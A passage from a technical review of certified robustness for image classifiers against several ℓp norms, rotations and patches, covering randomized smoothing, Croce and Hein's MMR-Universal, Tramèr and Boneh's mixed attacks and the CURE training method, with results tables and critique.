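The smaller of the two radii would guarantee that both versions keep the label, apart from such sampling errors. But it would make the ℓ2 guarantee very weak, because the uniform version had an average ℓ2 radius of only 0.005 to 0.010 in the tests that Nandi and colleagues report separately. The radii in the table are not directly comparable with certified accuracy, because they do not rule out abstentions.

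Smoothing once, with the sum of the two noises, would avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so the uniform noise can count as part of the base classifier when computing the ℓ2 radius. Likewise, the Gaussian noise can count as part of it when computing the ℓ1 radius. If the right label has probability 0.9 under the summed noise, with σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a single smoothed classifier has an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 and an ℓ1 radius of 0.8. However, the total standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.76, which makes a probability of 0.9 harder to reach. Nandi and colleagues use the summed noise only for training.

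Combining separate certificates also increases the risk of error. Cohen and colleagues accept a failure probability α of 0.001 per image, so a test set of 10,000 images may contain about ten false certificates. If a claim relies on two such certificates for the same image, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 0.002. Limiting each certificate's failure probability to 0.0005 keeps the total to at most 0.001. With k certificates, the limit for each is α/k. Nandi and colleagues do not describe dividing α in this way.

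Dividing α reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the right label and σ is 0.5, halving α reduces the radius by about 0.0005. The second round of sampling is a much bigger drawback, since it doubles the time per image.

### Rotations and patches

Certificates for other perturbation types rely on different structure. Whole-pixel shifts are the easiest to certify because every shift can be checked. If the classifier is right on all 49 shifts of an image by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, it is provably robust to those shifts on that image.

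A certificate for rotations has to cover every angle in a range, including those between any listed steps. A verifier can divide the range into short intervals and certify the image at the middle of each one against small ℓ2 changes. It then has to prove that no rotation within the interval moves the image further from the middle one than the certified ℓ2 radius. Intervals of 0.1° over a range of ±30° require 600 certificates. If these come from randomized smoothing, the total allowed failure probability has to be divided among all 600.

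For patches, a defence can classify many narrow bands of the image separately and take a vote. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 vertical bands that are 4 pixels wide, if bands may wrap around the edge. A patch 8 pixels wide touches at most 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of them. At worst, it moves 11 votes from the winner to the runner-up and cuts the lead by 22, so a lead of more than 22 votes proves that no such patch can change the label. The guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like, but it does not cover ℓ∞ noise, which can change all 32 bands.

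## Certifying all ℓp balls from two of them

On MNIST, a certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.1, and one for an ℓ1 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of about 0.036. Together they guarantee a larger ℓ2 radius, because a perturbation outside both balls must change at least one pixel by more than 0.1 and have a total absolute change of more than 1. Croce and Hein (2019) calculated the combined guarantee for every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*. They used the result to train the first networks with useful certificates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once.

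### The union of the two balls

Suppose a classifier keeps its label throughout an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, and neither ball contains the other. The smallest perturbation that reaches the edge of both balls changes one value by ε∞ and spreads the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ evenly over the other d − 1 values. Its ℓp norm is the guaranteed radius:

radius from the union = ( ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p − 1) )^(1/p)

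For MNIST, with ε₁ = 1, ε∞ = 0.1 and d = 784, one pixel changes by 0.1 and the other 783 by about 0.001 each. The ℓ2 radius is

√( 0.1² + 0.9²/783 ) ≈ 0.105

This is hardly more than the 0.1 that the ℓ∞ certificate gives alone. With more pixels, the rest of the change spreads more thinly, so the ℓ1 certificate adds even less.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of the two balls also contains every point on a straight line between them. Croce and Hein prove that the largest ℓp ball inside it has radius

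radius from the hull = ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. In the MNIST example, ε₁/ε∞ is 10 and α is 0, so the ℓ2 radius is 1/√10, or about 0.316. That is three times the radius from the union. Whenever α is 0, the ℓ2 radius equals √(ε₁ · ε∞), regardless of the number of pixels.

For a linear classifier, this ℓ2 radius follows from the dual norms. Let w be the weights and s the score, which an attacker has to bring down to zero. If the classifier is safe in both balls, then

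ε₁ · (largest |w|) ≤ s and ε∞ · (sum of |w|) ≤ s

The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest |w| times the sum of |w|, so it is at most s²/(ε₁ · ε∞). An ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation of length s/‖w‖₂, which is therefore at least √(ε₁ · ε∞).

No larger radius is possible in the MNIST example. If a classifier gives equal weight to ten pixels and ignores the rest, the best ℓ2 attack changes all ten by the same amount. At 0.1 per pixel, the perturbation has an ℓ1 norm of 1, an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.316, so it reaches the edge of all three balls.

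The hull improves most on the union when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d. Its ℓ2 radius is then about 3.8 times the union's on MNIST and 5.3 times the union's on CIFAR-10.

### Why the hull needs an affine network

The hull formula relies on the flat decision boundary of an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. A curved or bent boundary can enter the hull without touching either ball.

For example, a perturbation might change one MNIST pixel by 0.2 and a hundred others by 0.02 each. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.28, so it lies inside the hull, but its ℓ1 norm is 2.2 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.2, so it lies outside both balls. For any one image, a ReLU network can compute the largest change to a pixel and the total change across pixels, and return a wrong label only if the largest exceeds 0.1 and the total exceeds 1. Such a network is safe in both balls but fails on some perturbations just beyond an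 ℓ2 distance of 0.105. So without further knowledge of the network, the union formula is the best possible.

Trained networks seem to behave better than this. In their later work on fine-tuning, Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 networks at several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii, chosen so that the hull formula always gave an ℓ2 radius of about 0.62, while the union formula gave radii from 0.13 to 0.44. All the networks had similar accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which is consistent with the hull formula. But this evidence comes from attacks, and a certificate needs proof that the network is affine throughout the hull.

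### Linear regions

A ReLU network is affine as long as none of its neurons switches on or off. The inputs with the same pattern of active neurons form a linear region with flat sides, and the network can be a different affine function in each region. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, showed how to turn these regions into certificates for one norm at a time. For an image x, they compute two kinds of distance:

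distance to where a neuron switches = |z| / ‖v‖_q

distance to the decision boundary = (score of the right label − score of another label) / ‖u‖_q

Here z is the input to the neuron's ReLU, and v lists the rates at which z changes with each pixel while the network's input stays inside the region. The vector u lists the same rates for the difference between the two scores, and ℓq is the dual of the attacker's norm. For example, if z is −0.4 and depends on 25 pixels with a weight of 0.1 each, the neuron switches on at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4/2.5 = 0.16 and at an ℓ1 distance of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

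The smallest of these distances is a certified radius, because up to that distance the network stays affine and the predicted label stays the same. If the nearest boundary is a decision boundary, the radius is exact, since a perturbation of that size reaches another label. Croce and colleagues obtained exact radii for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

To cover several norms, Croce and Hein compute the smallest distance to a boundary in ℓ1 and in ℓ∞ and use these as ε₁ and ε∞ in the hull formula. This is valid because the boundaries are all flat and none cuts through either ball, so none can cut through the hull. The network is therefore affine throughout the hull and gives every point in it the same label.

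Every hidden neuron adds a boundary, and the small network in the MNIST experiments has about 4,800 hidden neurons. After ordinary training, some boundary nearly always lies very close to the image, so the certified radius is too small to be useful.

### MMR-Universal

MMR-Universal, Croce and Hein's training method, pushes the boundaries away from each training image. For a boundary at distances d₁ and d∞ in the two norms, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

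penalty = λ₁ · max(0, 1 − d₁/γ₁) + λ∞ · max(0, 1 − d∞/γ∞)

Here λ₁ and λ∞ are weights, and γ₁ and γ∞ are target distances, usually set to one to two times the radii used in testing. With a target of 0.1 in ℓ∞, a boundary at distance 0.05 adds a penalty of 0.5 · λ∞, and one beyond 0.1 adds nothing. The method averages this penalty over the nearest neuron boundaries and, separately, over all the decision boundaries. If the network misclassifies the image, the distance to at least one decision boundary is negative, which raises the penalty further.

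Training starts by pushing away the nearest 20% of neuron boundaries and gradually reduces this share to 5%. Pushing away many boundaries at once enlarges the regions faster than moving only the closest. It also keeps more neurons from switching when the image changes slightly, which helps other verifiers because unstable neurons make their bounds loose.

Croce and Hein rely on this second effect in their tests. They certify with two existing verifiers, one by Wong and Kolter for all three norms and an exact one by Tjeng and colleagues for ℓ∞ only, rather than with the hull formula. Both verifiers can also prove robustness where the network is not affine, but the results then cover only the balls they check. On MNIST, certified radii of 1 (ℓ1), 0.3 (ℓ2) and 0.1 (ℓ∞) then guarantee an ℓ3 radius of about 0.12, whereas the hull formula gives 0.215 in an affine region.

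### Results on four datasets

The table gives error rates in per cent. The lower bound on the union error comes from attacks and the upper bound from the verifiers, both computed on the first 1,000 test images. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing, and the traffic signs come from GTSRB.

| Dataset | Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Error on unaltered images | Union error, lower bound | Union error, upper bound |
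|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.04 | 12.4 | 20.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 18.57 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| Traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 15.98 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 46.96 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the verification gap is only 0.8 points. The larger gaps on the other two datasets come mainly from ℓ1. On MNIST, the ℓ1 error lies between 6.4% and 20.8%, while the ℓ∞ error is exactly 12.4%. The exact verifier works only for ℓ∞, so the ℓ1 upper bound may be too high. The lower bound may also be too low, because Croce and Hein used only gradient-based ℓ1 attacks, which gradient masking can defeat.

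They also tested 24 networks that other methods had trained to be certifiable in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ alone. For 21 of these, the upper bound on the union error was at least 98%. The three exceptions, all trained for ℓ2, were a Fashion-MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method (86.8%) and two traffic-sign networks trained with the earlier, single-norm version of MMR (80.9% without adversarial training and 84.8% with it). On traffic signs, the attacks alone caused an error of at least 57.6% in every single-norm network. The MMR-Universal network's error was at most 52.4%, so it is provably more robust to the union than any of them on these images.

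Networks trained for a single norm often had few errors under attack in the other norms, but the verifiers could not prove their robustness in those norms. For example, Wong and Kolter's ℓ∞ method produced an MNIST network with a certified ℓ∞ error of 4.4%. The ℓ2 attacks fooled it on only 2.8% of images, yet the verifier could not certify any image for ℓ2.

Adding adversarial training for the missing norm did not solve this. When Croce and Hein combined MMR for ℓ1 with adversarial training for ℓ∞ on MNIST, attacks from the union succeeded on 9.4% of images, fewer than for MMR-Universal. But the upper bound on that share was 100%, because the verifier certified no image for ℓ∞. They appear to have used only the faster verifier here, so the exact one might have certified some images.

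### What the certificates cost

The MMR-Universal network misclassifies 46.96% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about twice as many as an ordinarily trained network (23.29%). A network trained with the "max" strategy on all three norms misclassifies 35.41%. It also has a lower union error under attack than MMR-Universal (57.1% compared with 63.8%), but the verifiers could not certify it on any image for the whole union.

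The certified radii are also small. On CIFAR-10, they are between a fifth and a quarter of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii commonly used in adversarial training, and a sixth of the ℓ1 radius. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used larger radii of 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞, so these certificates do not show that MMR-Universal would have succeeded where Tramèr and Boneh's adversarial training failed.

The networks have only two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons. Croce and Hein also tried a larger architecture and report no significant improvement, but the two sets of upper bounds are hard to compare because they left out the exact ℓ∞ verifier for the larger networks, which take longer to verify. For ℓ1, they used the same verifier for both sizes, and the larger network improved the upper bound from 20.8% to 11.2% on MNIST but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10.

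Jiang and colleagues call their 2024 method the first deterministic one for several norms, though MMR-Universal came earlier. They certified union accuracies of 70.5% on MNIST and up to 29.3% on CIFAR-10, mostly at larger radii.

### Attacks that mix perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh also considered "affine" attacks, which combine two types of perturbation on the same image. The attacker chooses β between 0 and 1, then limits the first perturbation to β times its full budget and the second to (1 − β) times its own full budget.

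Mixing ℓp perturbations gives an attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. Suppose the best ℓ1 attack lowers the score by 0.4 and the best ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 0.6. With half the budget each, they lower it by 0.2 and 0.3, for a total of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from the ℓ∞ attack at full budget. The effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two full-budget effects, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

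The mixtures of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations are exactly the points in the convex hull of the two balls, so a certificate from the hull formula covers them too. Separate certificates for each ball do not cover the mixtures unless the network is affine between the balls.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixing perturbation types can make an attack on nonlinear classifiers stronger than choosing a single type. In their artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, they use radii at which some nonlinear classifier has a union error of at most 35%. An attacker who mixes types can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift the average of every weak feature to zero. The input then contains no information about its class, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%.

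Combining ℓ∞ noise with rotations and translations can strengthen an attack even on a linear classifier, because the damage from a rotation is not proportional to its size. The most damaging rotation may be small, which leaves most of the budget for noise. In Tramèr and Boneh's proof, a rotation or translation can move the strong feature to any of N positions. They construct an input with a score of 1.1, scaled so that the full noise budget and the worst move each lower it by 1, so neither attack succeeds alone. But the worst move uses only 2/N of the budget. With N = 49, the attacker can also add 96% of the noise, lowering the score to about −0.86.

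They then attacked real networks trained with the "max" strategy. To mix noise with rotations, they drew random rotations and translations within the reduced limits, ran an ℓ∞ attack on each transformed image with the remaining budget, and kept the worst result. To mix ℓ∞ with ℓ1, they updated the two perturbations in turn. They left out the ℓp mixture on MNIST because of gradient masking.

| Dataset | Perturbation types | Accuracy, one type per image (%) | Accuracy, mixed types (%) |
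|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ with rotation and translation | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ with rotation and translation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

Tramèr and Boneh conclude that mixing ℓp perturbations is no stronger than choosing one of them, as is the case for a linear classifier. The drop of 3.1 points is small, but it suggests the network is only approximately linear between the two balls. The drops with rotation are three to seven times as large. A developer who certifies a network separately for ℓ∞ noise and for rotations therefore has no guarantee against an attacker who slightly rotates an image and then adds noise.

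## Training with interval bounds for several norms at once

MMR-Universal gave a single network certificates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ at once, but only at small radii. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues instead extended interval-based training from ℓ∞ to a second norm. Their framework, CURE, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. It builds on SABR, which propagates a small box around an attacked image. Like SABR, CURE uses intervals only for training, and a verifier produces the proofs afterwards.

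CURE trains networks to be robust to ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. Jiang and colleagues also certify the trained networks for ℓ1, so the ℓ1 results show how much robustness carries over to a norm not used in training. The certificates are deterministic, unlike the ℓ1 and ℓ2 certificates that Nandi and colleagues obtained from randomized smoothing.

### A small box for ℓ2

For ℓ∞, CURE uses SABR unchanged. For ℓ2, it computes the loss on an image x as follows:

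1. Run an ℓ2 PGD attack inside a ball of radius ε₂ − τ₂ to find a harmful image x′.
2. Draw a box around x′ that extends by τ₂ in every pixel value.
3. Propagate the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting bounds.

Jiang and colleagues set τ₂ to 0.00001 times ε₂. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the box extends by only 0.000005 in each direction.

The box has to be small because it approximates an ℓ2 ball poorly. On CIFAR-10, its corners are about 55 times as far from its centre as its faces are. If τ₂ were 0.01 times ε₂, the box could stick out of the ℓ2 ball by up to 0.28, more than half the ball's radius. Training would then penalise the network for perturbations that no ℓ2 attacker can make. With the ratio Jiang and colleagues chose, the box sticks out by less than 0.0003. They tried four ratios from 0.01 down to 0.00001 and found that smaller boxes gave higher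 accuracy on unaltered images and higher certified ℓ2 accuracy.

Whether a box this small turns the method into adversarial training depends on how much the box grows inside the network. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), who introduced SABR in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers enlarge a box 10 to 100 times, while a ReLU layer scales a tiny box down in proportion to the share of active neurons.

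For example, take a network with seven weight layers and six ReLU layers, where a fifth of the neurons are active at each ReLU layer. The box's radius at the output is about 0.003 if every weight layer enlarges the box tenfold, which hardly affects the loss, but about 7 if every weight layer enlarges it thirtyfold, which could dominate the loss.

Propagating a small ℓ2 ball through the first layer and ordinary intervals through the rest could reduce the mismatch. By the dual-norm rule, a perturbation within an ℓ2 ball of radius τ changes a neuron's input by at most τ times the ℓ2 norm of its weights, whereas one within a box of the same radius can change it by τ times the sum of their absolute values. For a 3 × 3 colour filter with 27 equal weights, the ball's bound is about five times smaller.

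The verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the actual ℓ2 ball, so the final ℓ2 certificates do not depend on the box. These certificates are strong when the network is trained with CURE's ℓ2 loss alone. On CIFAR-10, this network has 56.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt, the much larger Lipschitz network, has 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. However, LipNeXt classifies far more unaltered images correctly (92.7% compared with 78.6%).

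### Three ways to combine the norms

The simplest versions of CURE resemble the strategies for adversarial training on several norms:

- CURE-Joint computes both losses for every image and trains on their average.
- CURE-Max computes both losses for every image and trains on the larger one.
- CURE-Random splits the images at random into two groups and uses the ℓ∞ loss for one group and the ℓ2 loss for the other.

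On MNIST, a pass over the training data takes 89 seconds with ℓ∞ alone, 101 seconds with CURE-Random, and 147 to 155 seconds with the methods that compute both losses for every image. As in adversarial training, choosing one norm per image avoids most of the extra training time.

### Two parts of the union error

For two norms, the union error has two parts:

union error = error in the worse norm + share of inputs robust to that norm but not to the other

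Suppose a network fails on 40 of 100 images under ℓ2 attack and on 30 under ℓ∞ attack. The union error is 40% if all 30 are among the 40, and 50% if ten of them are not. Training can lower the union error by making the network more robust in the worse norm or by making the failures in the two norms overlap more.

Jiang and colleagues use this split to prove an upper bound on the union error. The bound includes a term for the disagreement between the two norms' output bounds on images that the network already handles under one of the norms. The proof covers two classes, and Jiang and colleagues extend the idea to more classes by analogy.

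### Bound alignment

Bound alignment is the training term based on this idea. For each norm, the interval bounds give a worst-case difference between each wrong label's score and the right label's score. If all these differences are negative, the bounds certify the image. For images that the bounds already certify in one norm, the trainer converts each norm's list of differences into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function. It then penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

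alignment loss = average of Σ aⱼ · log( aⱼ / bⱼ )

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares for wrong label j in the two norms, and the average is over the selected images. RAMP, Jiang and Singh's adversarial training method, similarly brings a network's outputs under two attacks closer together.

The alignment loss compares the pattern of the differences but ignores their overall level. For example, with two wrong labels, the differences might be −1 and −2 in ℓ∞, which certifies the image, and 2 and 1 in ℓ2, which does not. Both lists give shares of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the alignment loss is zero even though the image counts towards the second part of the union error. The main loss has to correct such cases, so the theorem only loosely supports this particular penalty.

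### Gradient projection and fine-tuning

CURE-Scratch, the full method, adds twice the alignment loss to the CURE-Max loss. It also uses RAMP's gradient projection, which combines the weight changes from a pass on unaltered images, gₙ, with those from a pass of certified training, g꜀, separately in each layer:

new weights = old weights + β · max(0, cos) · gₙ + (1 − β) · g꜀

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, and β is 0.5. If the cosine is 0.2, the layer receives a tenth of the change from unaltered images and half of the change from certified training. If the cosine is zero or negative, the layer still receives half of the change from certified training but nothing from unaltered images. The radius grows during the early passes, and the trainer starts combining the changes this way once the radius reaches its full size. The extra computation takes 6 seconds on MNIST,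 24 on CIFAR-10 and 82 on TinyImageNet.

CURE-Finetune takes a network already trained to be certifiable in ℓ∞ and trains it further with the CURE-Max loss and bound alignment, for a fifth of the usual number of passes. The alignment is meant to preserve ℓ∞ robustness while the network learns to resist ℓ2 perturbations. Based on the MNIST timings, this takes less time than CURE-Scratch even if the ℓ∞ network has to be trained first. Training for 100 passes in ℓ∞ and fine-tuning for 20 takes about 12,000 seconds, compared with about 15,000 for 100 passes on both norms.

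### Certified union accuracy

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images ("clean") and certified union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, in per cent. All the networks are CNN-7s. The radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 are 0.3, 1 and 2 on MNIST; 8/255, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10; and 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255 on TinyImageNet.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, union | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, union |
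|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 98.7 | 38.5 | 51.8 | 3.5 | 28.3 | 12.9 |
| ℓ2 only | 99.4 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 36.2 | 2.9 |
| CURE-Joint | 98.7 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 21.4 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| CURE-Max | 98.7 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 18.2 |
| CURE-Random | 98.7 | 50.3 | 53.0 | 24.0 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| CURE-Scratch | 98.0 | 70.5 | 49.5 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 18.2 |
| CURE-Finetune | 98.5 | 63.2 | 40.2 | 29.3 | 28.1 | 16.6 |

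Training on both norms clearly helps, since even the simplest combinations raise union accuracy on every dataset, but the ranking of the combinations is much less clear. Jiang and colleagues report gains over ℓ∞ training of 32.0 points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 on TinyImageNet, each from a different version of CURE. The TinyImageNet gain comes from CURE-Random, which uses neither bound alignment nor gradient projection.

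The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network's higher union accuracy also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. It classifies only 40.2% of them correctly, 11.6 percentage points below the ℓ∞ network. CURE-Scratch might reach a similar union accuracy with settings that lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by as much, so the two results do not show that fine-tuning is the better method.

Jiang and colleagues verified at most 1,000 test images per dataset, and only 170 for TinyImageNet. With 1,000 images, a result of 26.3% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.7 points. With 170 images, a result of 23.5% has a margin of about ±6.4 points. CURE-Random's lead over CURE-Scratch on TinyImageNet amounts to nine images. The methods share test images, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest.

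One of the MNIST rows is probably wrong. At the larger radii, CURE-Joint and CURE-Random have identical results, both in the two columns above and for each separate norm (90.5% for ℓ∞, 76.3% for ℓ2 and 50.8% for ℓ1). Their results differ in tests on rotations and patches, so they are evidently different networks. A copying error is more likely than a coincidence in all five figures.

At smaller radii, training on a second norm adds little. With CIFAR-10 radii of 2/255 (ℓ∞), 0.25 (ℓ2) and 0.5 (ℓ1), union accuracy is 60.3% for ℓ∞ training and 61.2% for CURE-Scratch. At these radii, almost every image certified in ℓ∞ is also certified in the other norms. On MNIST, with radii of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the same order, ℓ∞ training reaches 94.9% and CURE-Scratch 97.5%. MMR-Universal certified only 79.2% on MNIST, with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii and a smaller ℓ2 radius of 0.3, although CURE's networks are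 also deeper.

### Where the improvement comes from

Splitting the union error shows what bound alignment and gradient projection change. With three norms, the second part is the share of images certified in the worst norm but uncertified in at least one of the other two. The percentages below come from the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the larger radii.

| Training | Worst norm | Certified error in that norm | Certified there but not in both others | Certified union error |
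|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | ℓ1 | 96.2 | 0.3 | 96.5 |
| CURE-Joint | ℓ∞ | 76.1 | 2.5 | 78.6 |
| CURE-Max | ℓ2 | 80.5 | 2.7 | 83.2 |
| CURE-Random | ℓ2 | 72.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | ℓ2 | 71.9 | 1.8 | 73.7 |
| CURE-Finetune | ℓ∞ | 69.8 | 0.9 | 70.7 |

The failures already overlap almost completely in every network, so reducing the second part further would gain little. CURE-Scratch's union error is 9.5 points lower than CURE-Max's, and 8.6 of those points come from higher certified accuracy in ℓ2. Bound alignment was designed to reduce the second part, but most of the benefit comes from better balance between the norms.

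Jiang and colleagues also added the two techniques one at a time. On CIFAR-10, bound alignment raised union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding gradient projection raised it to 26.3%. On MNIST, alignment raised it from 46.5% to 51.6%, and adding projection raised it to 70.5%.

The large effect of projection on MNIST is odd, because projection is meant to add useful changes from training on unaltered images, yet accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.6% to 98.0%. Certified accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.4% in ℓ∞, but rose from 78.2% to 85.9% in ℓ2 and from 51.9% to 71.5% in ℓ1. Projection also halves the weight change from each pass of certified training, which could alone weaken the pressure towards ℓ∞ robustness. Halving this change without adding anything from training on unaltered images would show how much the added part contributes.

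### The role of ℓ1

On MNIST, CURE-Scratch has certified accuracies of 89.4% in ℓ∞, 85.9% in ℓ2 and 71.5% in ℓ1, so ℓ1, the norm it never trains on, is the main limit on its union accuracy of 70.5%. Most of the TinyImageNet networks also have their lowest certified accuracy in ℓ1.

The ℓ1 balls are much smaller than those commonly used in adversarial training, with a radius of 1 rather than 12 on CIFAR-10. In all of CURE's tests, the ℓ1 radius is twice the ℓ2 radius, so an ℓ1 perturbation spread evenly over k pixel values can lie outside the ℓ2 ball only if k is less than four. The ℓ1 test therefore mainly adds perturbations that change very few values.

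On MNIST, the verifier probably fails to certify some images that are in fact robust to ℓ1 perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network kept 78.5% accuracy under attack at a radius of 10, five times the radius used here. Tools for ℓ1 certificates are less mature than those for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so a better verifier might raise union accuracy without changing the networks. Adding an ℓ1 loss to training might help too, but a box fits an ℓ1 ball even less well than it fits an ℓ2 ball.

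### How strong the comparison is

CURE's ℓ∞ baseline, SABR, is reasonable but not the strongest. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main ℓ∞ methods with the same architecture, better tuning and corrected code. They found that many published methods had been poorly tuned, and that the advantage of newer methods shrank once the older ones were trained the same way. The table compares certified ℓ∞ accuracy in per cent.

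| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | SABR, Jiang and colleagues | SABR, Mao and colleagues | MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.1 | 93.68 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.3 | 63.61 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.3 | 35.34 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.4 | 20.96 | 27.73 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, better tuning of SABR adds 3.3 points to ℓ∞ accuracy, while CURE-Scratch adds only 0.9 points to union accuracy. Since ℓ∞ accuracy determines union accuracy at these radii, a well-tuned ℓ∞ network might beat CURE-Scratch without ℓ2 training. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP certifies more images in ℓ∞ than any version of CURE, the best of which reaches 25.9%. Jiang and colleagues report that newer ℓ∞ methods have poor union accuracy on their own, but acknowledge that the methods could be extended to several norms.

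Better tuning cannot explain the gains at the larger radii, because the two SABR results at 8/255 are almost the same and an ℓ∞ network's union accuracy of 3.5% is far below that of every version of CURE. The differences between versions of CURE are less reliable, partly because Jiang and colleagues chose the weight of the alignment loss by comparing union accuracies on the same CIFAR-10 task.

Their results also don't include a measure of variation between training runs. This variation is about half a point for ℓ∞ training alone, but it could be larger for ℓ1, which CURE does not control directly. The choice of test images can also affect the results. Le and Cao trained ten networks to detect frost in pictures of Mars and certified each on two sets of 50 images. At some radii, the correlation between the results on the two sets was as low as 0.31. The choice of images probably matters less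 for CURE, because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training and CURE's TinyImageNet sample is more than three times as large as each of their sets.

No independent replication of CURE appears to have been published. Recent work on several norms has often continued to rely on attacks. In August 2026, for example, Zhang and Wang compared Robust CurveMoE with two other methods trained on attacks and measured union accuracy only under attack.

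### Rotations and patches absent from training

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 helps against other kinds of perturbation. They used separate verifiers for geometric changes and for patches of 2 × 2 pixels. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the MNIST networks trained at the larger radii.

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ only | CURE-Joint | CURE-Random | CURE-Scratch |
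|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 30° | 54.6 | 55.9 | 54.8 | 51.0 |
| Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 20.9 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 24.3 |
| Rotation up to 5° with scaling, contrast and brightness | 82.5 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Rotation up to 2° with shearing, scaling, contrast and brightness | 95.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| 2 × 2 patch | 68.9 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 77.4 |

For geometric changes on MNIST, the benefit is negligible. CURE-Scratch averages 64.0% over the four tests, compared with 63.4% for ℓ∞ training, and does worse on large rotations. On CIFAR-10, the average gain is up to 6.8 points.

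The network trained only on ℓ2 has 0.0% certified accuracy in all four geometric tests. It classifies 99.4% of unaltered digits correctly and would surely recognise most of them after a rotation of 2° or less, so these scores reflect loose bounds rather than a lack of robustness. Its 0.0% in ℓ∞ at a radius of 0.3 is more believable as a measure of its robustness, because PGD at that radius reduced Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ2-trained network to 0.4% accuracy.

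Patches are a harder test of whether robustness carries over. A 2 × 2 patch can turn four black MNIST pixels white, which is an ℓ1 change of 4 and an ℓ2 change of 2, both twice the radii used for certification. CURE-Scratch still gains 8.5 points over ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against patches is 0.0% for ℓ∞ training, 10.1% for CURE-Scratch and 16.0% for CURE-Random. CURE-Joint and CURE-Max, the other two combinations, reach at most 0.2%, so training on both norms is not enough to give certified robustness to patches.

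## Whether the gap grows with more perturbation types

CURE and MMR-Universal can be used to test the fourth claim, that certified defences fall further behind as perturbation types are added. Tramèr and Boneh called this "likely" in 2019 but gave no argument for it. Their comparison is between two networks, so it combines the verification gap with the training gap. The verification gap of a single network is easier to reason about.

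### What arithmetic allows

An image counts towards the verification gap of a union if it survives every attack but lacks a certificate for at least one type. It then also counts towards the gap of that type, because it survives that type's attack without a certificate. Averaged over all images, this gives an upper limit:

verification gap of the union ≤ gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gapₖ

However, the gap does not have to grow. Suppose the verifier cannot certify an image for ℓ1, and an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on it. The image counts towards the ℓ1 gap but not towards the union's gap, because the network is not robust to the union on that image.

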